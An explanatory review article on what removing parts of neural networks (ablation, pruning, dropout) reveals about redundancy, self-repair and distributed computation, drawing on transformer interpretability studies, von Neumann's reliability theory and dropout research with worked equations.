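# Redundancy, self-repair and pruning as evidence for distributed computation in neural networks

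## What is removed from a network, and how the damage is measured

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an English sentence, into an output, such as its French translation, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers used in these steps, adjusting them until the outputs are right. The network can therefore work without anyone knowing what each part does. One way to find out is to remove a part and see what goes wrong.

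Removing one part of a network often does very little damage. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads (small units that carry information from one word of a sentence to another) one at a time from an English-to-French translation system. Of the 96 heads in the part of the system that reads the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in 4 of those 8 cases the translations improved.

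One possible inference is that the output combines many small contributions, any of which can be lost with little effect, roughly as the pressure of a gas comes from all of its molecules and not from any particular one. Such a computation is usually called *distributed*.

Removing neurons one at a time can miss damage that appears only when several are removed together. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found an example in four neurons of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. The intact model had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of about 13.5. Removing any one of the four neurons left perplexity between 13.4 and 13.7. Removing three raised it to about 30 at most, but removing all four raised it to 386,563.

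Some researchers want to build a theory on the gas comparison. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory will mostly describe aggregate statistics. They cite the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which accurately describes real, finite volumes of gas. Their other example is networks of infinite width, where one can describe the whole population of neurons without tracking each one. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) starts from the same idea, that large-scale regularities emerge from many interacting parts.

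Describing a network by averages is safe only if the details of its individual parts average out. Simon and colleagues list safety among the reasons for wanting a theory, since it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, but they also prefer accurate predictions of the average case to strict bounds on the worst one. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) seeks guarantees, or at least diagnostics, for when fine-grained fluctuations can be ignored. The difference between the average and worst cases matters in practice. When Qin and colleagues removed up to a thousand neurons at random from models with 70 billion or more weights, perplexity rose only gradually. Anyone who had tested those models with random damage alone would have judged them sturdy and missed the handful of neurons whose joint removal wrecks them.

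### The parts of a transformer

A network's *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts. A *neuron* multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes on the result. Most of the recent evidence about removal comes from *transformers*, the kind of network used in today's language models, and these have further structure.

A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token position. This vector is called the *residual stream*. The network has a stack of layers, each with two kinds of components. An *attention head* compares the current position with other positions, assigns each a weight, and brings in a weighted mixture of their information. An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) is a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position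 separately.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the residual stream as a shared communication channel. The token's own vector goes in first. Each head and each MLP layer then reads the stream, computes something and adds its output back. Because components only ever add, whatever one of them writes can reach any later component, including one many layers further on. The final residual stream at a position is therefore a sum:

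$$r = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

Here $e$ is the vector for the token itself, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of that layer's MLP. To predict the next token, the network rescales $r$ and uses it to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary.

Every transformer has this additive form, even one in which a single head does all the computation for some task, so a sum with many terms is not by itself evidence of distributed computation. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses the fact that zeroing one head's output removes exactly that head's term and leaves the other heads in the same layer unchanged. Heads in later layers read the altered stream, however, so their own terms may change in response.

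A *component* is any part whose removal someone studies, such as a weight, a neuron, a head or a whole layer. The same network can look general-purpose or specialized depending on the size of the components removed. The models that Li and Subramani examined have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. For each of six tasks, they removed the components that seemed to matter most. When the components were heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own set reduced accuracy on that task barely more than removing another task's set did (the gap was 0.7 percentage points by one of their two selection methods). When the components were neurons, removing a task's own set did far more damage to that task than removing another task's set.

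The word "neuron" also means different things in different papers. Li and Subramani use it in the usual sense, for a unit inside an MLP layer, while *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* uses it for one output dimension of an attention head.

### Dropout, pruning and ablation

People remove parts from networks for three quite different purposes, and the results bear on the inference in different ways.

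*Dropout* removes neurons temporarily during training. Each training step sets a new random selection of neurons to zero, and the network has to produce its answer with the rest. After training, all the neurons are active again. If a network trained this way still works after random losses later on, that is not very surprising, because it was trained under similar losses.

*Pruning* permanently removes chosen parts of a network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Michel and colleagues ranked attention heads by how sensitive the model's error was, on average, to switching each one off, then deleted heads starting from the bottom of the ranking. They could delete 20 percent of the heads in their translation system, and 40 percent of those in the language model BERT, with no noticeable loss. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Performance therefore depended on keeping most of the heads,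 even though most were expendable individually.

They did this without retraining. Many pruning methods retrain the network afterwards, and the surviving weights may then take over the function of the removed ones. In that case, the experiment shows what a smaller network can do, but not how the original did it.

*Ablation* is temporary and is used to study a network. The experimenter overwrites a component's output during a run, records what happens, and then lets the component work normally again. The weights never change, which makes ablation the most direct of the three for studying how an intact network works. The difficulty is that later components still read the residual stream, so the experimenter has to replace the missing output with something.

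### What to put in the gap

*Zero ablation*, the simplest choice, replaces a component's output with zeros. *Mean ablation* replaces it with the component's average output over some set of inputs. *Resample ablation* uses the component's output on a different, randomly drawn input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a fourth method, which uses the constant value that does the least damage.

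Setting a component's output to zero often does more than remove the information it carries. Suppose that a head always writes a value close to 5 in some direction of the residual stream, whatever the input. Later layers learned their weights with that value present, so a zero is an input they never received in training (unless the training included dropout of whole heads), and they may respond strangely. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) makes the general point that a zero can be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) adds that zeroing a component with no bearing on the task might still disrupt later components that do have one. The damage would then be wrongly attributed to the zeroed component.

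Mean and resample ablation keep the network closer to its normal range than zero ablation does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that these methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve whatever is constant. In the example, the head's mean is about 5, so mean ablation would barely disturb the network and the head would appear unimportant. Zero ablation could make the same head appear essential.

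*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a small model's weights into subcomponents and traces one of its predictions. Removing all but one subcomponent of the attention output in one layer lowered the probability of the predicted symbol only from 0.547 to 0.498. Removing the remaining subcomponent, which behaves like a constant offset, essentially destroyed performance, probably because it sets the typical size of later activations rather than because it does any sophisticated computation.

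Qin and colleagues removed the four neurons in Llama by zeroing them. The collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision, which rules out rounding error. The neurons may carry information about the text, or they may supply a constant that the rest of the network can't do without, and the test doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. The collapse still shows that we can't conclude from harmless single removals that no part matters, but it is weaker evidence that the four neurons compute anything interesting.

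No replacement is right in every case. If a component only ever outputs +1 or −1, its mean may be 0, a value it never takes. Resampling inserts a value that the component really produced, but for a different input, which adds noise, so experimenters average over many draws. Inserting the mean can even do significantly more damage than zeroing, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in image-recognition networks. A plausible explanation is that units in such networks already output zero for many images.

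### Measures of damage

For a language model the broadest measure is *perplexity*. Take a text of $T$ tokens and look up the probability $P$ that the model gave to each token $x_t$, given the tokens before it. Then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 13.5 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 13.5 tokens. Llama's vocabulary has roughly 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 386,563 is worse than guessing at random, because the damaged model assigns high probability to the wrong tokens.

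Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, so a harmful removal can look harmless. If a head matters for only one token in fifty, and removing it cuts the probability of the right answer on those tokens by a factor of about 2.7, the average log-probability drops by only 0.02 and perplexity rises from 13.5 to about 13.8. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that the significant contributions of attention heads are sparse in this way. Some of its measurements used only the 2 percent of tokens on which a given head contributes most.

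A narrower measure follows a single prediction. The score that the network computes for each possible next token is a *logit*, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one logit on its own says little. The *logit difference* avoids this by subtracting the score of a chosen wrong token from the score of the correct one. After "The capital of France is", for instance, one might subtract the logit of "Lyon" from the logit of "Paris". Rushing and Nanda deal with the problem in another way, by shifting all the logits so that their average is zero. (They also use the phrase "logit difference" for something else, the change in the correct token's logit when they ablate a head.)

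Any of these measures can record either of two effects. A component's *direct effect* is the change in the output that its own contribution causes while every other component stays fixed at its value from the intact run. Its *total effect* is the change in the output when the experimenter ablates the component and lets everything after it respond. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes both definitions from the theory of causal inference. The direct effect is easy to compute because the final residual stream is a sum, and each component's term adds its own share to each logit. The shares add exactly only if one also freezes the factor by which the network rescales the stream at the end, as McGrath and colleagues do.

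Suppose the correct token has a logit of 3.0, of which an attention head contributes 0.5, a later MLP layer contributes 0.4, and everything else contributes 2.1. If we replace the head's output with something that contributes nothing and hold the rest fixed, the logit falls to 2.5, so the head's direct effect is 0.5. If we instead run the network again with the head ablated and let the MLP layer respond to the altered residual stream, the layer might contribute 0.7 instead of 0.4. The logit would then be 2.8, so the total effect of the ablation would be a loss of only 0.2. Rushing and Nanda use the same figures for such a head, and they call the 0.3 difference between the direct and total effects *self-repair*.

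The two effects can also differ in the opposite direction. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early layers of a language model with 7 billion weights, the total effects were large and the direct effects were close to zero, because those layers influence the final scores almost entirely through later layers that depend on their output. A total effect near zero is harder to interpret. The component may have contributed nothing, or it may have contributed substantially and later components compensated for its removal. The ablated run alone isn't enough to determine which happened.

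## How a network can keep working after losing parts

Several mechanisms can keep a network's output nearly the same after it loses a component. Each mechanism alone can be described by a simple equation, although a real network may combine them. Below, $k_i$ is 1 when component $i$ is in place and 0 when an experimenter has removed it, and $y$ is the output for a given input.

In *averaging*, many components each give a noisy estimate $z_i$ of the same quantity, and the output depends on their mean:

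$$y = \frac{\sum_i k_i z_i}{\sum_i k_i}$$

Losing a few estimates leaves the mean roughly where it was. The division by the number of survivors matters here. A network that only adds up contributions has no such division, so its output shrinks as components disappear, unless a later normalization step or the experimenter scales it back up. (Theorems about very wide layers describe networks that come close to averaging.)

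With *parallel copies*, a few components each carry out the same function in full, and any one of them suffices. If there are three copies and the correct output is $g$, then

$$y = g\,[1-(1-k_1)(1-k_2)(1-k_3)]$$

The bracket equals 1 unless all three copies are gone.

A *standby backup* contributes little in the intact network and takes over when the usual component fails. If A is the usual component and B the backup,

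$$y = k_A\,g + (1-k_A)\,k_B\,g$$

In some pairs of duplicate genes, a mutation in one gene can lead to higher activity in the other, according to *Feature Identification of Compensatory Gene Pairs without Sequence Homology in Yeast*.

An *idle part* contributes nothing to the behavior that the experimenter measures, so the output is a function of the other components alone:

$$y = F(k_j : j \neq i)$$

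This has to hold whatever else the experimenter removes. Otherwise the part might be a backup that nothing has yet called on.

In *standing opposition*, a downstream component B always subtracts a fraction $c$ of the signal $u$ that A writes, so it subtracts less when that signal is missing:

$$y = k_A\,u - c\,k_A k_B\,u$$

Removing A, whose direct effect is $u$, lowers the output by only $(1-c)u$ because B stops subtracting $cu$. This can look like repair even though B hasn't taken over any of A's function. McGrath and colleagues saw possible examples of both repair and reduced subtraction in the same experiments. After an ablation, a later attention layer contributed more and late MLP layers subtracted less.

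One behavior can involve several of these arrangements at once. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) examined the circuit (the set of connected components behind a behavior) that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit's connections formed OR gates (any one input is enough), ADDER gates (the inputs sum) and AND gates (every input is necessary). The OR gates mostly joined functions in nearby layers, and the ADDER gates typically spanned the longest distances.

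Geneticists have also had trouble telling useless parts from those whose loss other parts can compensate for. According to *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*, deleting any one of about 80 percent of yeast genes has no effect on viability or growth rate in several environments. When researchers tried a large collection of chemical and environmental stresses, however, nearly every gene proved necessary for optimal growth in at least one condition. Duplicate genes accounted for only a small part of the compensation, and the review credits most of it to genes with unrelated functions, though *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* notes that other work has challenged this last claim. Similarly, an attention head that looks idle on one set of sentences may matter on untested text.

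### Distributed codes and parity

None of these five arrangements quite matches the original meaning of "distributed" in neural network research. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts a *local* representation, which uses one unit for each thing, with a *distributed* one, which uses a pattern over many units for each thing, so that every unit helps to represent many things. This definition describes how a network encodes information and doesn't imply that the network can spare any of its units.

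Parity makes the gap obvious. Suppose that $n$ components each hold a value $x_i$ of +1 or −1, and the network has to report whether the number of −1s is even. The answer is the product

$$y = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$$

When a network computes the parity of $n$ binary values, flipping any one value flips the answer. If we replace one value with a random one, the network is right half the time, no better than guessing. When the values are independent coin tosses, even $n-1$ of them carry no information about the answer. The computation depends evenly on all its parts, yet it can't survive the loss of one, so fragility isn't evidence that a computation is localized. Robustness isn't evidence that a computation is distributed either, because three copies of one localized mechanism are also robust.

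Why, then, do distributed representations have a reputation for surviving damage? Hinton and colleagues analyze a network that maps the spelling of a word to its meaning, and their formula makes the reason visible. Each unit in the middle of the network responds to a set of $w$ words and supports every feature of meaning that any of those words has. A feature (say, "is an animal") turns on only if all $u$ of the middle units active for the current word support it. If each feature belongs to a proportion $p$ of words, a wrong feature turns on with probability

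$$f = \left[1-(1-p)^{w-1}\right]^{u}$$

If $p = 0.1$ and $w = 5$, the bracket is about 0.34. With ten active units, $f$ is about 0.00002. Losing one of them raises $f$ to about 0.00007, if the threshold for turning a feature on adjusts to the number of units still active. With one active unit, $f$ is 0.34. The network tolerates damage because it has more units than it needs, and a distributed code without spare units would not.

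Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind, with 20 words and 20 middle units, until it was right 99.9 percent of the time. Removing a middle unit typically caused a few more errors on several words and did not wipe out any one word. This gradual decline is called *graceful degradation*. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors, and in 83 of them it produced exactly the meaning of another word. If each word had depended on its own unit, the network would have failed on the missing unit's word every time, making about 500 errors in 10,000 tests spread evenly across the words.

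In their most informative test, Hinton and colleagues added noise to the connections of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, and then retrained the network on only some of the words. Accuracy on the omitted words also improved substantially, even though the pairings of spelling and meaning were random. All the weights help to store all the words, so retraining on some words removes noise that was hurting the others. This wouldn't happen if each word had separate units, and they regard the effect as a qualitative signature of distributed representation. It is better evidence than graceful degradation alone, which spare copies could also produce.

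They also thought a system could be both distributed and localized. In their view, it needs separate modules for very different kinds of things, such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each module.

### Majority votes and bundles

The classic theory of surviving failure through extra parts is older than trainable networks of this kind. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each malfunction at random. (The lectures appeared in print in 1956.)

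One of his answers is to feed the same input to three identical machines and take the majority answer. If each machine errs independently with probability $\eta$, and the device that takes the vote malfunctions with probability $\varepsilon$, the result is wrong with probability

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

With a perfect voting device, machines that err 10 percent of the time give a combined error of 2.8 percent. If the voting device fails 8 percent of the time, repeated voting settles at an error of about 10 percent. If it fails a sixth of the time or more, repeated voting moves the error toward 50 percent. The full construction is also impractically large, since each additional step of the computation roughly triples the number of parts. A computation of 160 steps would take about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many parts.

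Von Neumann's more practical scheme replaces every wire with a bundle of $N$ lines. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 percent of the lines are active and "no" if at most 7 percent are. Errors build up as bundles pass through the machine, so at intervals a restoring stage groups the lines at random into threes and outputs the majority of each group. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the lines was wrong before this stage, about $3\alpha^2 - 2\alpha^3$ will be wrong afterward, so an error rate of 21 percent falls to less than 12 percent. For parts that malfunction 0.5 percent of the time, von Neumann estimated the risk of failure at 2.7 percent with 1,000 lines and at less than one in a billion with 10,000. If the parts malfunction more than about 1 percent of the time, larger bundles cannot make the risk arbitrarily small.

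The three machines resemble parallel copies, except that a broken machine in his setting gives a wrong answer, so two good ones have to outvote it. An ablated component ideally outputs nothing, so a single good copy can be enough. The bundles are closer to averaging, because the message depends on the proportion of active lines and not on any particular line.

Both constructions rely on errors being independent. Von Neumann included the random regrouping for this reason, and he warned that without it a machine may amplify its errors instead of canceling them. Training does not guarantee independence, since neurons that learned from the same data may well make the same mistakes.

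### A worked example

Suppose that 100 components each estimate the same quantity, with independent errors of mean 0 and variance 1. If the output is rescaled to average over the $m$ components that remain, its mean squared error is $1/m$. With all 100 components, the error is 0.01. Losing half of them doubles it to 0.02, which is still small, and with only 10 left it is 0.1.

The independence assumption makes a surprising difference. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of $\rho$, the error is

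$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the error is 0.109 for 100 estimates and 0.118 for 50. The full set's error is about eleven times larger than before, but removing half the estimates raises it by only 8 percent. A network can therefore look more robust to removal because its components' errors are correlated.

Suppose a function has three parallel copies, and we remove each independently with probability $p$. We lose all three with probability $p^3$, which is 0.125 when $p$ is 0.5. If we know where the copies are and remove only those three, the function always fails, however many other components remain.

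Finally, suppose that 10 of the 100 components are essential and the other 90 are idle. If we toss a coin to decide whether to keep each component, all ten essential ones survive with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about 0.001, so randomly removing about half the network nearly always breaks it. But someone who knew which components were essential could delete the other 90 without harm. Under independent averaging, deleting any 90 would multiply the error by ten. The fact that careful pruning can remove most of a network is therefore, if anything, evidence against averaging.

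### Telling the arrangements apart

The example suggests comparing the damage from removing components at random with the damage from removing chosen ones. Chosen removal does far more damage when a few components are essential or a function has only a few copies, but the difference is small when the network averages many estimates. If the estimates' errors vary independently from input to input, no fixed set of 50 is worse to lose than another. Someone who could see the errors on one input could do more damage by removing the 50 highest estimates. If the errors are normally distributed, the average of the rest would be too low by about 0.8, for a squared error of 0.64 instead of 0.02. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, because the search may have missed the critical set.

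Another test plots the error against $m$, the number of components kept. If the network averages its components, the error should fall smoothly in proportion to $1/m$, but the average error over many random removals can be smooth for other reasons. Suppose a network has three copies of a component and outputs the correct value, 1, unless it loses all three, in which case it outputs 0. Removing each copy independently with probability one half gives a mean squared error of 0.125. Averaging eight independent, unbiased estimates, each with variance 1, also gives 0.125.

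An experimenter can tell averaging from copying by removing a random half of the components many times and comparing the results. If the network averages eight estimates, most removals leave the output moderately wrong. If it keeps three copies of a function, seven removals in eight leave the output exactly right, and the other one loses it completely. This only works if the experimenter measures one function at a time. If a benchmark depends on a thousand functions with three copies each, removing a random half of the components will destroy about 125 functions nearly every time. The score then varies little between removals and falls smoothly as more components are removed, as it would under averaging.

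What remains is the *interaction* between two removals, the joint effect of removing both components minus the sum of their separate effects. If $L$ is the output of the intact network minus its output after a removal, the interaction is

$$I_{AB} = L(AB) - L(A) - L(B)$$

The equations above give the following losses (with $A$ and $B$ set to zero in the parity case):

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction |
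|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed contributions $a$ and $b$ | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | 0 |
| Two parallel copies | 0 | 0 | $g$ | $+g$ |
| A with standby backup B | 0 | 0 | $g$ | $+g$ |
| A essential, B idle | $g$ | 0 | $g$ | 0 |
| A opposed by B | $(1-c)u$ | $-cu$ | $(1-c)u$ | $+cu$ |
| Both necessary, as in parity | $g$ | $g$ | $g$ | $-g$ |

Averaging with rescaling isn't perfectly additive, but with 100 estimates the interaction is on the order of a hundredth of the separate effects. A large positive interaction is therefore evidence against averaging. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured one among attention heads in GPT-2 small. Such an interaction doesn't identify the mechanism, because copies, backups and standing opposition all produce one. Removing B alone distinguishes opposition from the other two, because the output then rises.

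These signs hold only if we measure losses in the output itself. If 100 components each add 0.1 to an output of 10, removing ten of them without rescaling lowers the output by 1, and so does removing a different ten. Removing all twenty lowers it by 2, so the interaction is zero. But the squared errors are 1, 1 and 4, because squared error grows as the square of the fraction removed. The joint damage therefore looks twice as bad as the sum of the separate damages, even though the contributions add.

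Accuracy can mislead in a similar way. Suppose that ten components each add 0.3 to the score of the correct token and that the best wrong token has a fixed score of 2. Removing any three leaves the correct token ahead, at 2.1, and removing a fourth puts it behind. Someone who recorded only right and wrong answers would see no effect and then a sudden failure, as if the network had run out of spare copies. Perplexity also exaggerates joint damage because it is an exponential, but the collapse that Qin and colleagues found in Llama appears in average log-probability too. Removing any one of the four neurons lowered it by at most about 0.015, and removing all four lowered it by about 10.3.

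Researchers also disagree about which sign means redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied a network trained on the gene activity of single cells, and treated joint effects *smaller* than the sum of the individual effects as redundancy. It reports ratios of 0.74 for pairs of features and 0.59 for triplets from the same biological pathway. Two features may well overlap in this sense, each disrupting much the same things downstream. But the last row of the table has the same sign, even though neither part there can substitute for the other. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) proves that, for three-input parity, no single signed score can represent together what parts contribute individually, what they duplicate and what they contribute only in combination.

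Removing parts in pairs may not reveal all of a network's redundancy. With three parallel copies, every pairwise interaction is zero, and the loss appears only when all three are removed. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. One model that Li and Subramani studied has 1,188 heads and MLP layers, the most of any in their study, which make about 705,000 pairs and 279 million triplets. Sampling pairs at random can also miss much of the redundancy. In a simulated gene network, *A Network Model for the Correlation between Epistasis and Genomic Complexity* found that duplicating up to half of the nodes made the network more robust but had much less effect on interactions. Strong positive interactions appeared only when more than half of the nodes were duplicated.

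Gong and colleagues avoid checking every combination by starting with a set of components that they already suspect produce the behavior. They remove that set and look for other components whose ablation now does more damage than before. The change in a component's effect is exactly the sum of its interactions, of every order, with the removed set. They also prove that some step like this is necessary, because in the intact network a perfectly dormant backup and an idle part can have the same activation, the same influence on the output and the same single-ablation effect.

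*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) tests for a substitute without needing to know where it is. The test ablates a part twice, once in the full network and once in a stripped-down circuit containing only the parts believed to matter. If the damage is much greater in the circuit, something outside the circuit was probably compensating for the part's loss in the full network. In a toy model of redundancy, this test revealed many attention subcomponents that the extracted circuit had missed.

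Even a complete set of ablations can't distinguish two parallel copies from a component with a standby backup if the experimenter records only the final output. For two copies, the bracket in the parallel-copies equation multiplies out to $k_A + (1-k_A)k_B$, which is the backup equation. Recording what B writes can distinguish them, because a parallel copy writes the same thing whether or not A is present, while a backup starts writing, or writes more, once A is gone. The final output can therefore stay unchanged after ablation without any component responding to the damage. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) constructs networks that have no repair mechanism but produce results that look like self-repair. Deleting any one of several carriers of a signal leaves the decision unchanged, but replacing that carrier's value with its value from another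 input flips it.

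## Dropout robustness

Dropout is a training method that sets a random selection of neurons to zero at each step. Networks trained this way keep working after losing random neurons, which people often cite as a sign that neural networks distribute their computation. The original purpose, described in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), was to stop large networks from *overfitting* rather than to make them tolerate damage. Overfitting means learning accidental patterns in the training examples that don't hold for new ones.

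### How dropout works

For each training example, the procedure drops each unit independently with probability $p$, the dropout rate. If unit $i$ outputs $h_i$, the next layer receives $k_i h_i$, where $k_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. The procedure then computes the error of this *thinned* network and adjusts the weights that were used. Srivastava and colleagues often found it best to drop half of the internal units and a fifth of the inputs.

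After training, every unit is active again, so the next layer would receive too much. At a rate of 0.5, four units that contribute 3 each supply a total of 6 on average during training and 12 afterward. Multiplying the outgoing weights by $1-p$ brings the total back to 6. (Many programs instead divide the surviving outputs by $1-p$ during training and leave the final weights alone.)

A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible thinned versions, which all share one set of weights, and most of them are never used in a training step. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the rescaled full network as a fast way to approximate the average prediction of this ensemble. When they tested the approximation on handwritten digits, they had to average the predictions of about 50 randomly thinned networks to match the rescaled network, and adding more helped only slightly.

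The ensemble interpretation of dropout describes an average over whole networks and doesn't imply that the units inside them average anything. In a network with parallel copies, most of the thinned versions may give the same right answer.

Srivastava and colleagues attribute the benefit of dropout mainly to the prevention of *co-adaptation*, in which a unit is useful only because particular other units correct its mistakes. They compare this to conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people are a better way to create havoc than one plot of fifty. If a plot needs all its members and each turns up with probability 0.9, the plot of fifty succeeds about once in 200 attempts, while at least one of the small plots succeeds 99.99 percent of the time. If each person turns up only half the time, at least one small plot still succeeds in 27 percent of attempts.

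### Beyond the trained rate

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos and colleagues measured how far robustness extends. They trained a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer one on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and a 50-layer one on ImageNet (a large photograph collection). Some versions learned the true labels, while others were trained with some or all labels shuffled, so that a network could fit the mislabeled images only by memorizing them. The researchers then zeroed more and more units, repeating this in ten random orders, and tracked accuracy on the training images.

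In all three cases, the networks that had to memorize lost accuracy sooner. The proposed explanation is that memorizing uses more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit a necessary part. A similar difference also appeared among 200 networks trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, where the five that did best on new images tolerated removal better than the five that did worst.

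Morcos and colleagues trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on either true or completely shuffled labels. Both kinds lost little accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. The shuffled-label networks began to fail soon after. The true-label networks held up much better, and about equally well at all three rates, so the dropout rate doesn't explain how far their robustness extended.

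Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorizing network can protect information by copying it to several units, but that dropout encourages it to make only as many copies as the dropout rate used in training requires. To keep the chance of losing every copy of an item at or below 1 percent, a network needs two copies at a rate of 0.1, three at 0.2 and four at 0.3. Removing 60 percent of the units would then destroy 36, 22 and 13 percent of the memorized items respectively, which is consistent with accuracy falling past the trained rate. This explanation is plausible, but nobody observed the copies directly. The experiment tracked total accuracy over many images, which could also decline past the trained rate if the network spread each item over many units.

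CIFAR-10 networks trained with *batch normalization*, which standardizes the mean and spread of each unit's activity during training, were also consistently more robust to the removal of units than networks trained without it. This is more informative than the dropout result in one respect, because batch normalization never removes units, so the networks became robust to a kind of damage they had not encountered in training.

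Later work confirmed that removing a single unit does little overall damage, but showed that the unit can still matter for particular classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed units from a network that recognizes 365 types of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percent.

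Looking only at the worst-hit of 365 classes would reveal some large drops in accuracy by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, each a mixture of many units, and this lowered accuracy on single classes less. They then found that removing the five units that mattered most for a given class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 percent, while removing randomly chosen units barely changed it. This gap is hard to explain if the network averages over the whole layer.

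Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with dropout, which removed half the units in the last convolutional layer during training. (A convolutional layer applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image.) Removing a single unit from that layer after training did much less damage to any class than it had in the original network. In the layer before it, which had no dropout, removing a single unit did more damage than in the original, so the network relied more heavily on particular units there.

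Dropout also left fewer units in the last convolutional layer that matched a recognizable visual concept. Srivastava and colleagues found roughly the opposite in a one-layer network that reconstructs digits, where dropout turned seemingly meaningless units into detectors of strokes and edges. So dropout's effect on how localized a network's features are varies.

### Copies, averages and codes

Dropout penalizes any arrangement that fails under random losses, but several arrangements can survive them. Suppose that 12 units have to report a quantity whose true value is 1. In an averaging design, each unit gives an independent estimate with variance 0.12, and the next layer takes the mean, rescaled by $1/(1-p)$ as in dropout. In a copying design, the units form three groups of four. A group gives the exact answer if all four of its units survive, and one working group is enough. The expected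 squared errors are

$$E_{\text{average}} = \frac{p+0.12}{12(1-p)}, \qquad E_{\text{copies}} = \left[1-(1-p)^4\right]^3$$

| Dropout rate | Averaging | Three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
| 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.824 |

Training minimizes the error under dropout, so here it favors copies at dropout rates below about 0.07 and averaging at higher rates. The copies do badly at high rates because each one needs all four of its units. If a single unit could give the exact answer alone, 12 copies would beat averaging at every rate. Predicting which arrangement a network will learn therefore requires knowing both the dropout rate and how many units a working copy needs.

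It matters, too, how the next layer reads the units. The copying design assumes a nonlinear reader that can ignore missing groups. For a reader that only takes a weighted sum, Srivastava and colleagues show that dropout is equivalent, on average, to ordinary linear regression with an added penalty. For inputs of equal size, the penalty is proportional to

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i w_i^2$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on input $i$. Suppose two units carry the same signal. Putting a weight of 1 on one of them gives a sum of squares of 1, while putting 0.5 on each gives 0.5, so dropout favors splitting the weight evenly. The two copies then behave as an average.

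Srivastava and colleagues doubted that dropout would usually lead to copying, which they call a poor defense against dropout for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to send it over a noisy line. A code can do better with the same number of units. Suppose four units must store two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Copying stores $a, a, b, b$ and loses a number when both of its copies are dropped. Storing $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$ makes both numbers recoverable from any two remaining units, as long as the missing units are identified. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the chance of losing at least one number is about 2 percent with copies and 0.4 percent with the code.

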